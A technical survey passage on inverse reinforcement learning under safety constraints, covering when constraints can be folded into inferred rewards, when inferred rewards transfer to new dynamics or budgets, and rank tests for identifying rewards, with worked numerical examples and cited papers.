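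Strong duality therefore still holds, but the absorbed reward is (0, 0), so every policy is optimal for it, including one that always plays action 2 and breaks the cap. With a slightly smaller Lagrange multiplier the agent always plays action 2, and with a slightly larger one it never does, so no multiplier makes 3/4 the only optimal share.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version. In some constrained problems, every reward that unregularised IRL could return has optimal policies that violate the constraints. This happens because a constrained problem may have only random optimal policies, while an unconstrained one always has a deterministic optimal policy. If mixing two actions is optimal without constraints, both actions must be equally good, so it is also optimal to always take the less safe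 one, which violates the constraints.

Even a small amount of entropy restores the equivalence, but the equivalence may be fragile. With entropy weight β and a true reward gap of 1, the gap after absorbing the constraint is β ln 3, which is 0.011 at β = 0.01. If the observer then underestimates the penalty by 0.01, the odds of action 2 rise from 3:1 to about 8.2:1, and the agent plays it with probability 0.89 despite the cap of 0.75. At β = 1, the same error would change the probability by about 0.002. Absorbing the constraint is therefore riskiest when the expert is close to a perfect maximiser.

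### What absorbing the constraints saves

The main evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of this choice comes from the reverse problem, where the reward is known and the constraints are not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that methods for this problem assume an observable reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Both problems use the same expression, the reward minus a multiplier times the constraint cost.

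Inferring a constraint usually takes three nested optimisations, over the cost function c, the multiplier λ and the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that λ and c affect the problem only through their product. If the class of cost functions contains all non-negative multiples of its members, a separate λ is redundant. They prove that the problem then reduces to two levels and, for suitable linear classes, to ordinary IRL.

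They tested this on five simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds per task. The constraints mostly put part of the track off limits. They measured how often each method broke a constraint and how much reward it collected before the first violation. Their basic version had fewer violations than a standard method with an explicit multiplier, and the difference was significant on three of four summary statistics. A version with three extra stabilising techniques also collected significantly more reward on all four statistics.

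These results show that the simpler method can compete, but not that removing the multiplier caused the improvement, because the two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies. The researchers had little success when they rebuilt the standard method on their own algorithm. Results varied a lot between seeds, and in two of the five tasks the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. The simpler method has a clearer practical advantage in that the researchers tuned only the constraint function's learning rate for each task.

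Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the amount of data needed. One method learns a correction to the known reward, which absorbs the constraint, and the other learns a separate cost function. Both can query any state-action pair and receive a sampled next state and an expert action. The goal is to estimate the whole set of feasible answers to accuracy ε. Up to logarithmic factors, these numbers of samples are sufficient:

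| Method | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| Reward correction | 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Separate cost function | γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and R is the largest possible reward. The second bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. It also contains a constant σ that grows when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's policy. To learn a cost function, the observer has to identify the unused actions that would have earned more than the expert's, because the expert must have avoided them to satisfy the constraint.

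Both formulas are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the second method always needs more data. In Yue and colleagues' gridworld experiments, however, the reward correction converged faster in the original environment.

Absorbing the constraints saves little when they are known, because the observer already has the cost function and does not need to infer which actions it rules out. The algorithm that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use for known constraints adds only one multiplier per constraint, which it updates alongside the reward and the policy. Their guarantee also requires the same number of demonstrations with or without constraints. The remaining reason to absorb known constraints is convenience, for example when an observer wants to use existing IRL software that cannot handle budgets.

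### When the penalty does not fit

The reward can absorb a constraint only if the reward class can express the corresponding penalty. Suppose that in the two-state environment the limit is on how often the expert presses "switch", and the observer considers only rewards that depend on the state. Under any such reward, an unconstrained agent picks state 1 as its next state with the same probability from both states. An expert who must limit switching is more likely to pick state 1 when already there than when in the other state. No reward in the class reproduces this behaviour without the constraint. With the constraint, the true location reward, which is in the class, reproduces it perfectly. Absorbing the limit would require a larger class, which would make the inferred reward more ambiguous.

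Even if the class is large enough, the right penalty depends on the starting state, the dynamics, the budget and the rest of the reward. In the two-state environment with the budget on time in state 1, suppose only the starting state changes, from 0 to 1. An agent with the absorbed reward still picks state 1 as its next state with probability 0.56, but it now spends the first step there too. Its discounted share of time in state 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.60, which exceeds the budget. The correct penalty rises from 0.75 to about 1.25.

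A new task can have the same effect. Lindner and colleagues prove that two experts under the same constraints but with different rewards may have no penalty in common. For example, let an expert's gap be how much more reward it gets from action 2 than from action 1. If action 2 is capped at probability 3/4 and there is no regulariser, experts with gaps of 1 and 2 both play it three quarters of the time. A penalty reproduces this behaviour only if it makes the two actions equally good, so it must be 1 for the first expert and 2 for the second. The problem remains with entropy regularisation. At β = 1, the penalty of 0.90 that keeps an expert with a gap of 2 at the cap would let one with a gap of 3 play action 2 with probability 0.89.

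Yue and colleagues show how such a penalty fails in a small grid with a forbidden cell on the direct route to the goal. The goal is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.7. At the cell where the routes divide, a penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell reduces the value of the direct route to 1.9, while the detour is worth 2.4. They then double the goal reward and make some moves unreliable. The direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour about 4.0, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. More generally, they prove that the penalty fails when the changes raise the value of a forbidden action, relative to the permitted ones, by more than the margin the penalty had left between them.

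They found the same pattern in four larger gridworlds. The new environments raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. There, the learned reward corrections led to constraint violations, while the learned cost functions led to safe policies with rewards close to the expert's. In a test with a positive budget, where only the goal reward changed, the correction was safe up to a reward of 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 upwards. The cost function remained safe up to 2, the highest value tested.

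A very large penalty can avoid this for an outright ban, because an agent that never enters a forbidden cell never incurs the penalty. It doesn't work for a budget. In the one-state problem, with a penalty of 100 on action 2, the agent would practically never play that action, although the cap allows it three quarters of the time.

A separately learned cost function can also be unsafe. In another example from Yue and colleagues, the true cost of a route is 1 and the budget is 0.8 (leaving out a common discount factor). A learned cost of 0.85 rules out the route. If the dynamics change so that the agent reaches the costly cell only 90% of the time, the learned cost falls to 0.765 and the route appears to be allowed, but its true cost is 0.9, which is still over budget. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) similarly argues that an inferred constraint depends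 on the dynamics of the system that produced the data. An observer given the true cost function avoids this problem, so the argument for keeping constraints separate is stronger when they are known.

Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless say that their simpler method loses nothing in transfer. The two papers are compatible because they reuse the result differently. Hugessen and colleagues propose reusing the learned cost as a constraint in the new task and computing a new multiplier for it. Yue and colleagues test a correction that stays in the reward with its old weight, and keeping that weight causes the failures, whichever algorithm produced it.

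### Choosing by what will change

Whether to model the constraint when inferring the reward is a separate decision from whether to impose it on the agent that will use the reward. Imposing the constraint prevents violations, as long as some policy can meet the budget. Modelling it during inference matters when the agent should do more than the expert was allowed to do.

The one-state problem shows the effect of each decision. The true gap is 2. The observer saw the expert under a cap of 0.75 and inferred the absorbed gap of 1.10. The table gives the probability of action 2 under new caps.

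| New cap | Expert | Absorbed reward alone | Absorbed reward with the new cap imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Without the cap, the agent loses about 0.065 under the true objective: it gives up 0.26 in reward and gains 0.20 in entropy. The loss is small because the cap constrained this expert only slightly. If the true gap were 10, the capped behaviour and the absorbed reward would not change, but the loss from removing the cap would be about 1.94. The observer cannot tell from the demonstrations which loss to expect.

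The result in the first row holds more generally. With a single cost and unchanged dynamics, tightening the budget can only raise the correct penalty weight. The absorbed reward already includes the old weight, and the imposed constraint adds the difference, so the agent behaves exactly as the expert would. When the correct weight falls, the agent still applies the old one and is too cautious.

Modelling the constraint during inference keeps the true reward among the candidates, so further evidence or a restricted reward class can identify it, as a restricted class did in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld experiment. An observer who absorbed the constraint into the reward can reverse that choice by adding the multiples of the active costs later, provided they kept a record of the costs and budgets and did not restrict the reward class.

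This leads to a rule for known constraints:

- If the dynamics, starting states, budgets and task all stay the same, the observer can absorb the constraints, provided the expert's randomness is large compared with the likely error in the price.
- If a single budget will only become tighter, the observer can still absorb the constraint but must impose the new budget on the agent.
- If a budget may be relaxed or removed, or if the task, starting states or dynamics may change, the observer should model the constraints during inference and impose them again afterwards.

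When it is unclear what will change, modelling the constraints is the better default because it adds only one multiplier per constraint. If the dynamics change, imposing the constraints keeps the agent within its budgets, but the shaping ambiguity in the reward remains and can still make the agent pursue the wrong goal.

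## Testing whether an inferred reward will carry over to a new environment

In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved exactly when all candidate rewards still lead to the same optimal behavior after the environment changes. If the dynamics may change even slightly and the budgets may change freely, this requires the observer to have identified the reward up to a constant.

### The condition for exact transfer

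Generalisation requires all candidate rewards to lead to the same optimal behaviour in every new environment considered. The observer can apply this definition without knowing the true reward, because it only involves comparing the candidates with each other. The true reward is one of the candidates, so if they all agree, they also agree with the expert. The new environments differ from the original only in their dynamics and budgets, while the constraint costs, discount factor and starting distribution stay the same.

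The theorem assumes a steep, strictly convex regulariser, Slater's condition in the original environment, and a reward class that contains the expert's true reward rᴱ. The new environments can have any dynamics within some fixed distance of the original dynamics P₀, however small that distance is, and any budgets. IRL generalises to all of these environments if and only if every candidate reward equals rᴱ plus a constant.

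The "if" part holds because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The "only if" part means that no weaker form of identification is enough, including identification up to potential shaping.

### Why weaker identification is not enough

The proof shows that if a candidate r leads to the same behaviour as rᴱ in all these environments, then r − rᴱ is constant.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour start by loosening the budgets until no constraint is active, because an active budget can hide a difference between two rewards. The description of the candidate set also applies in the new environments, provided they satisfy Slater's condition. To check that condition, they take an occupancy measure that has slack in every budget and puts positive weight on every state-action pair, and move it to the nearest point that satisfies the new flow equations. If the dynamics have changed only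 a little, this move is small, so the new point still has slack in every budget and positive weight on every pair.

Without active constraints, the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour under new dynamics P are exactly those that differ from rᴱ by an element of the shaping subspace of P. The difference r − rᴱ must therefore lie in the shaping subspace of every nearby P. To finish the proof, we only need to find two nearby dynamics whose shaping subspaces share only the constants.

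A pair that need not be near P₀ comes first. Arrange the states in a line. Under one set of dynamics, action 1 leaves the agent where it is, and action 2 moves it to the next state, or leaves it in place at the end of the line. Under the other set, the two actions trade effects. Suppose that a potential η under the first set gives the same shaping rewards as a potential η′ under the second. If s⁺ is the state that follows s, then

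(1 − γ) η(s) = η′(s) − γ η′(s⁺) for action 1

η(s) − γ η(s⁺) = (1 − γ) η′(s) for action 2

Write d for η − η′. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

d(s) = γ (d(s) + d(s⁺)) / 2

So d(s) is γ times an average of two values of d. Because γ is less than 1, the largest absolute value of d must be zero, which makes d zero everywhere. The two potentials are therefore equal, and either equation then gives η(s) = η(s⁺). The potential is the same in every state, so the shared shaping change is a constant. Extra actions only add equations and cannot enlarge the overlap.

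To bring the pair close to P₀, the proof mixes each of the two dynamics with P₀, giving the original dynamics a small weight τ. The two shaping subspaces share only the constants whenever a particular determinant is nonzero. This determinant is a polynomial in τ and is nonzero at τ = 1, so it has finitely many zeros, and we can choose τ as small as we like while avoiding them.

The shaping subspace has one dimension per state, and the constants span only one of these dimensions. Therefore, if the observer places no restriction on the reward and there is more than one state, IRL never generalises to all nearby dynamics and all budgets. To generalise this widely, the observer has to restrict the reward class or watch the expert in several environments.

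### Swapping the two buttons

The two-state environment shows the failure in numbers, which are calculations from the theory and not results in the paper. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, so the expert presses each button half the time. The shaping rewards for the potential η = (0, 1) explain this behaviour equally well. Now the buttons swap effects, while each reward stays with its state and button:

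| State | Button | Next state before | Next state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | switch | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1 | stay | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | switch | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before the swap, the agent received a reward of 1 for leaving state 1. After the swap, it receives 1 for each step it stays there, which totals 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 if it stays forever. Staying in state 0 forever gives a reward of −0.9 per step, or −9 in total. With β = 1, an agent with this reward chooses state 1 as its next state with odds of e^1.8, or about 6 to 1. An agent with the true reward would still choose each state with equal probability.

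Multiplying all the rewards in the table by any number k also gives a candidate reward. This candidate predicts odds of e^(1.8k) after the swap, so some candidate predicts each possible preference between the two states.

Much smaller changes cause the same problem. Suppose each press has the opposite effect with probability τ. A candidate with multiple k then favours "stay" in state 0 and "switch" in state 1 with odds of e^(1.8kτ). At τ = 0.05 and k = 1, the agent presses the favoured button with probability 0.52, barely different from the expert. At k = 20, the probability is 0.86, as high as after a complete swap with k = 1. However small the change in dynamics, a candidate with a large enough k will magnify it. If the observer can bound the size of the reward, small changes have a limited effect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used this fact in 2024 to prove approximate transfer from a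 single expert to nearby dynamics.

Choosing one candidate reward by convention does not solve the problem. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward to be transferred is defined only after such a choice. They fix the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy. This covers several normalisations common in economics and IRL, such as setting the reward of a particular action to zero or making the rewards in each state add up to zero.

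The next table shows the probability that an expert chooses state 1 as the next state under each of these two conventions. The expert has the location reward, which is 1 for each step in state 1.

| Reward | "Switch" in state 0 | "Switch" in state 1 | "Stay" in state 0 | "Stay" in state 1 | Before swap | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Rewards in each state add up to zero | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
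| "Stay" always pays zero | 9 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.00000004 |

Both conventions give a unique reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly. After the swap, one makes the agent prefer the wrong state, and the other keeps it in that state almost permanently. A normalisation is therefore harmless for reproducing the expert's behaviour, but for transfer it is an assumption about what the expert wants and needs its own justification.

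### When only the budget changes

As long as the dynamics stay the same, only active constraints can make the candidate rewards lead to different optimal policies. With a single constraint, all candidates lead to the same optimal policies under any tighter budget that some policy can meet with slack, but they may lead to different ones under a looser budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not state this result, but it follows from their description of the candidate set.

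Suppose the expert used the whole old budget. The absorbed reward is then the same, up to shaping, for every candidate. Under a tighter budget, an agent with the absorbed reward behaves exactly as the expert would, so all candidates lead to the same behaviour. If the expert had not used the whole old budget, the candidates would differ only by shaping and would agree under every budget.

In the one-state problem, suppose the observer saw the expert choose action 2 with probability 0.75 under a cap of 0.75. Every reward gap of at least 1.10 is consistent with that behaviour. Two of these candidate gaps, 1.2 and 2, both predict a probability of 0.5 under a cap of 0.5, but they predict 0.77 and 0.88 with no cap. Under a looser cap of 0.85, the candidate gaps predict every probability from 0.75 to 0.85. An operator who relaxes a safety limit should plan for the agent to use all of the new budget,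 since the old behaviour does not rule this out.

This guarantee no longer holds for tighter budgets when there are several constraints, because tightening one can create slack in another. Suppose one state has three actions. The total probability of actions 2 and 3 can be at most 0.8, and the probability of action 2 at most 0.4. An expert at both limits plays the three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. These probabilities fit a reward that makes actions 2 and 3 equally good, each 0.69 better than action 1, but they also fit a reward that adds another 1.10 to action 2.

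Now the joint cap falls to 0.5. An agent with the first reward plays actions 2 and 3 with probability 0.25 each, while an agent with the other reward plays them with probabilities 0.375 and 0.125. Neither agent reaches the separate cap of 0.4 on action 2 any more, so their policies now reflect how strongly each prefers that action. Lowering the separate cap to 0.35 as well would not restore agreement, because the agents would then play action 2 with probabilities 0.25 and 0.35.

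Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested transfer to looser budgets in a gridworld with 36 cells. The expert's reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The learner knew the expert's exact occupancy measure and inferred one reward value per cell. The researchers then compared the learned policy with the expert's, under the original budgets and after removing them.

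| Method | Loss under original budgets | Loss without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints modelled | 0.0000000002 | 0.0017 |
| Constraints ignored | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Modelling the constraints gave an almost perfect match under the original budgets and a small loss once the limits were removed. Ignoring them led to a loss about 350 times as large. The small loss is for the one candidate reward that the algorithm happened to return, whereas the theorem covers every candidate. This reward class includes the constraint costs, so adding a large multiple of an active cost would have given another candidate. Without the limits, that reward would have led the agent into the restricted areas.

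### Checking a particular new environment

Under the theorem's strict standard, two candidate rewards fail if they lead to even slightly different behaviour, however small the resulting loss. They must also agree in every nearby environment, including ones that no agent will ever face. In practice, an observer may care only about the loss from the one reward that the algorithm returns. Villin and colleagues use this weaker standard, measuring the worst loss over a finite list of dynamics.

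Even under the exact standard, weaker identification may be enough if the reward only has to carry over to a few environments. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restated their theorem for any full-dimensional set of dynamics, meaning a set that contains some dynamics and all sufficiently small changes to them. A single new environment, or a short list of them, is not such a set, so the theorem does not cover it.

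An observer who knows the new dynamics P can check two candidates directly. Let D(s, a) be the difference between their rewards, and look for a potential η that satisfies

η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] = D(s, a)

for every state and action, with the expectation taken under P. If there is a solution, the difference is a shaping change in the new environment too, and the candidates agree there under every budget. If there is none, they disagree whenever the budgets are loose enough to be inactive.

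For the swapped buttons, the reward of −0.9 for remaining in state 0 requires η(0) = −0.9 / 0.1 = −9, and the reward of 1 for remaining in state 1 requires η(1) = 10. The reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 would then have to be −9 − 0.9 × 10 = −18. The candidate's reward for this move is 0, so no potential fits all three rewards.

In larger environments, a local change leaves most of the shaping ambiguity harmless. Suppose the new environment changes the outcome of only one action in one state, as when a door closes. A shaping change stays harmless if the expected value of its potential after that action is the same in both environments. This is one linear condition, so with 36 states it leaves at least 35 of the 36 shaping dimensions harmless. The remaining dimension can still cause a large loss, but the observer needs to resolve only one uncertainty instead of 35.

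The theorem also depends on the regulariser being steep. Otherwise, candidates can agree everywhere even though the observer has not identified the reward. In the one-state problem with half the squared length as the regulariser, experts with gaps of 2 and 5 both play action 2 as often as any cap allows. Their rewards differ by more than a constant, but changing the budget cannot reveal the difference.

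The case where budgets can change only slightly is also unsettled, because the proof requires budgets loose enough to make every constraint inactive. For an unrestricted reward class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the same result when the budgets stay near their original values. A rigorous proof, which they left for future work, would need to show that optimal behaviour changes continuously with the dynamics.

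### Rewards that depend on the next state

If a reward r(s, a, s′) depends on the next state s′, behaviour under fixed dynamics reveals only its average over next states. Skalse and colleagues call any change to the reward that preserves these averages S′-redistribution.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in an appendix that the candidate set for these rewards is the usual one plus all such redistributions. With n states and m actions, there are n²m reward values but only nm averages, so redistribution adds nm(n − 1) dimensions of ambiguity. The paper gives n(nm − 1), which is too large when there is more than one action. In the two-state environment, redistribution adds four dimensions to the two from shaping.

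Redistribution explains the transfer failure that Skalse and colleagues proved for these rewards. Wherever the dynamics of the two environments differ, we can find a reward that has the same averages as the true one in the old environment and any averages we like in the new one. For example, suppose an action leads to states A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and its average reward is zero. A reward of −100 for reaching A and 900 for reaching B fits this average. If the probabilities change to 0.8 and 0.2, the average rises to 100. This works for any two different probability distributions, because the two averages give two independent equations for the rewards.

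The result applies to any data source computable from the expert's action values, so assuming a different kind of rationality does not avoid it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it and uses it to show that the learned reward can give an action any advantage in the new environment, whatever the discount factor.

When rewards depend on the next state, exact transfer no longer requires identifying the reward up to a constant. A candidate that differs from the true reward by η(s) − γη(s′), where s′ is the actual next state, has the same optimal policies under all dynamics, although the difference is not a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their proof does not carry over directly to these rewards and would have to account for redistribution. They leave open what the right condition is.

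This also shows that using rewards of the form r(s, a) means assuming that the reward for an action stays the same when its consequences change. If the expert in the two-state environment wants to arrive in state 1, an observer who uses rewards of this form could identify the matching button reward exactly, and the agent would still head for the wrong state after the swap. The observer therefore has to decide whether the expert values the action itself or its outcome before relying on the theorem.

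Other kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can determine the reward of every possible transition, if people make errors exactly as the model assumes and the observer has unlimited data. Such comparisons would remove the ambiguity in the example with states A and B, but not in the example with swapped buttons, because after the swap, pressing "stay" in state 0 leads to state 1, a transition that was impossible in the original environment.

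## Narrowing the candidates by restricting the reward

Observers often know something about the form of a reward before they see any behaviour, for example that it depends only on where the agent is. They can discard every candidate that lacks this form. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave a test for whether this leaves only the true reward. The test requires the dynamics, the discount factor, the constraint costs and the allowed form, but no demonstrations.

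### The rank test

The test covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, written r = Φw. Each column of Φ lists the value of one feature for every state-action pair, and w contains the unknown weights. A feature might be 1 in one cell of a grid and 0 everywhere else.

With a steep, strictly convex regulariser, any two candidate rewards differ by a shaping change plus some combination of constraint costs. If both rewards are weighted sums of the features, so is their difference. So if zero is the only weighted sum of the features that equals a shaping change plus a combination of constraint costs, the true reward is the only candidate left.

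Linear algebra turns this into a calculation. Let E be the matrix with one column per state and a 1 for every pair that belongs to that state. The columns of E − γP then span the shaping subspace U. Put the constraint costs next to them to form Ξ = [E − γP, Ψ]. The condition is

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. If the features and the columns of Ξ share some directions, the rank of the combined matrix is less than the sum of the two separate ranks by the dimension of the overlap. The test involves building the matrices with one row per state-action pair and computing the three ranks numerically.

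If the features pass the test, an observer can recover the reward exactly. This includes the constant, because constants are shaping changes and features that can add up to a constant always fail. The recovered reward also transfers to any new dynamics and budgets, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features.

Small sets of features are more likely to pass. With n states and m actions, the space of rewards has nm dimensions. Shaping takes up n of them, and each independent constraint cost takes up another. A set can't pass if it has more features than there are dimensions left. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that fewer features make the reward easier to identify, and gives a corresponding condition for two experts.

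### Three cases with one feature

In the two-state environment, let the only feature be "being in state 1". The reward is then w for each step in state 1 and zero for each step in state 0, and the true w is 1. The matrices have these columns:

| State | Button | Feature | Potential of state 0 | Potential of state 1 | Cost of time in state 1 | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
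| 0 | switch | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | stay | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | switch | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two potential columns are always part of Ξ. A cost column joins them only if there is a budget for that cost.

| Budget | rank Φ | rank Ξ | rank[Φ, Ξ] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | passes |
| On time in state 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | fails |
| On switching | 1 | 3 | 4 | passes |

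Without a budget, the observer only has to rule out shaping. A shaping change that gives zero for both buttons in state 0 must have a potential of zero in both states, so it cannot reproduce the feature. The expert heads for state 1 with odds of e^(0.9w), so the observer can calculate w from these odds.

With a budget on time in state 1, the feature and the constraint cost are the same column. If the expert uses the whole budget of 0.5, every w of at least 0.25 explains the behaviour, as calculated earlier. Restricting the reward has removed the ambiguity from shaping but not the ambiguity from the constraint.

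A budget on switching also changes the expert's behaviour, but in a way that the observer can separate from the reward. Suppose the agent starts in state 0 and at most 30% of its discounted button presses may be "switch". By calculation, the expert then heads for state 1 with probability 0.65 from state 0 and 0.84 from state 1. The log odds are 0.61 and 1.69. If d is the difference in value between the two states and ξ is the multiplier on switching, then

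0.9d − ξ = 0.61 from state 0, and 0.9d + ξ = 1.69 from state 1

The multiplier discourages the expert from leaving either state, whereas the reward makes it favor state 1 whichever state it is in. Solving the equations gives ξ ≈ 0.54 and a difference of d ≈ 1.27. About 0.27 of this difference arises because an expert already in state 1 rarely needs to switch. The rest is the reward, w = 1, which the observer recovers exactly even though the budget is active.

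The test is pass/fail, so passing it does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose there is no budget and each button has its usual effect with probability 0.51 and the opposite effect otherwise. The features still pass, but the log odds are only 0.018w, so an error of 0.01 in the log odds would change the inferred reward by about 0.56.

### When the test fails but only one candidate remains

The test is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof allows every constraint cost to have any weight, positive or negative. In the actual candidate set, only active costs appear, and their weights are non-negative.

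Inactive costs matter more in practice. Suppose one state has three actions with rewards of 0, w and −w, and the probabilities of actions 2 and 3 are each capped at 0.4. The costs and the constants together span all three dimensions, so the test must fail. But if w = 1 and β = 1, the expert plays the actions with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. The cap on action 3 is inactive, and the observer can recover w = 1 from the odds between actions 1 and 3. The test passes if the observer drops the inactive cost.

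The sign of the weights matters only if an active constraint has a multiplier of zero. In the same example, suppose w = 0 and both caps are exactly one third. The expert plays each action a third of the time, which meets both caps exactly, and would do the same without them. A positive w would push action 3 below its cap, and a negative w would do the same to action 2, so only w = 0 fits. The test fails even though both caps are active and the reward is unique.

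An observer cannot plan for this coincidence. If all active constraints have positive multipliers, the candidate set extends both up and down along each cost, so the test is exact for the class of all weighted sums once the observer has dropped the inactive costs. The version with all the costs is stricter, but a single calculation, made before any demonstrations, covers every budget level that leaves some slack.

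### Rewards that depend only on the state

A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. This suits transfer to new dynamics, because a state keeps its reward even when the actions that lead to it change. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied tasks that each consist of an environment and a known extra reward, which is added to the person's unknown reward. They proved that two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks if and only if they differ by a constant.

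The constant remains because it adds the same amount to every policy's score. In the rank test, the full class of state-only rewards has Φ = E, and the columns of E add up to a constant, so the test always fails. The observer can allow for this by accepting exactly one dimension of overlap, or by setting the reward of one reference state to zero, as Amin and colleagues do. Setting one state's reward to zero is harmless because it only fixes the constant, unlike setting the reward of "stay" to zero in the earlier example, which also chose a potential.

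Cao and colleagues worked out when an observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant, for an expert with entropy regularisation and no constraints. If two such rewards explain the same behaviour, they differ by a shaping term η(s) − γE[η(s′)], where η is a potential. This term cannot depend on the action, so in each state all actions must lead to the same expected potential at the next state. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials have this property.

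If the dynamics are deterministic, this becomes a condition about which states the agent can choose between. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The same holds for random dynamics if each state has at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states. Cao and colleagues say this clarifies an earlier condition by Fu and colleagues, which was insufficient on some readings.

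The condition can fail on a chessboard. Suppose a token must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so it alternates between black and white squares. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose the reward rises by 0.9 on every black square and falls by 1 on every white one. If the token starts on a black square, it gains 0.9 and then loses 0.9 × 1, and each later pair of steps also cancels, so its total discounted reward does not change. If it starts on a white square, the total always falls by 1. The choice of moves affects neither result, so we cannot tell from the expert's behaviour whether it prefers black squares. This ambiguity matters if a new agent can stay still, because it could then remain on a black square indefinitely. If the expert could stay still on even one square, it would not have to alternate colours at every step, and the ambiguity would disappear.

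The condition also fails if part of the state is beyond the agent's control, such as the weather. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the reward cannot be identified in that case, however many experts are observed. A wrongly inferred bonus for sunny days does no harm while nobody can change the weather, but it could mislead a learner that can.

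An observer can partly check the state-only assumption against the data. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits an unconstrained expert exactly when some function v satisfies

β log(π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s)) = γ (E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀])

for every state and action, where a₀ is any fixed action. There are usually many more equations than unknowns, so most policies do not satisfy them. In the two-state environment, the equations require the same odds of heading for state 1 from both states.

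Restricting the reward to depend only on the state is less helpful when the budgets limit time in certain states. The cost of such a budget also depends only on the state, so the class of state-only rewards contains it, and the ambiguity from an active budget remains. To remove this ambiguity, the observer needs a narrower class that excludes the cost. A budget on actions, like the one on switching, may not cause this problem.

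Amin and colleagues instead let the learner choose the extra reward. Their algorithm uses one environment in which each state has an action that stays there and another that leads to a reference state worth zero. If the learner adds −0.5 to a state's reward and the person still stays there, the person's own reward for that state must be at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining range in all states at once, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. This works even for an unregularised expert, because the known extra reward provides a scale. The method makes the strong assumption that the learner can set up such an environment.

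When the learner cannot choose the environment, varying the extra reward provably still works if the available policies differ enough in how they divide their time among states. If some combination of state rewards gives every policy the same total, no extra reward can reveal that combination.

### Rewards that seldom change or use few features

Assuming that the reward stays the same over time is sometimes enough to narrow the candidates. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment presses a button only twice, and nothing after that has any value. On the last press, an expert with the location reward has no reason to prefer either button and presses each half the time, while an expert with the button reward still presses the rewarded button with probability 0.71. The last press therefore distinguishes the two experts, although their first presses would be identical, as they are in the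 version without an end.

In general, behaviour near a known end reveals immediate rewards, and earlier behaviour reveals preferences over future states. Extending a result by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues prove that this behaviour can identify an unrestricted reward r(s, a) up to a constant. With deterministic dynamics, it can do so if the agent can stay in its starting state and has at least one more step than it needs to reach the farthest state. The observer must also know the reward at the end, and must see many runs because the expert's policy changes from step to step.

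Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study unconstrained experts that act for a fixed number of steps and whose reward may change at any step. This makes the ambiguity worse than with a fixed reward, because there is a free potential for every state at every step. To choose among the candidates, they propose taking either the reward that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features, where the features are unknown.

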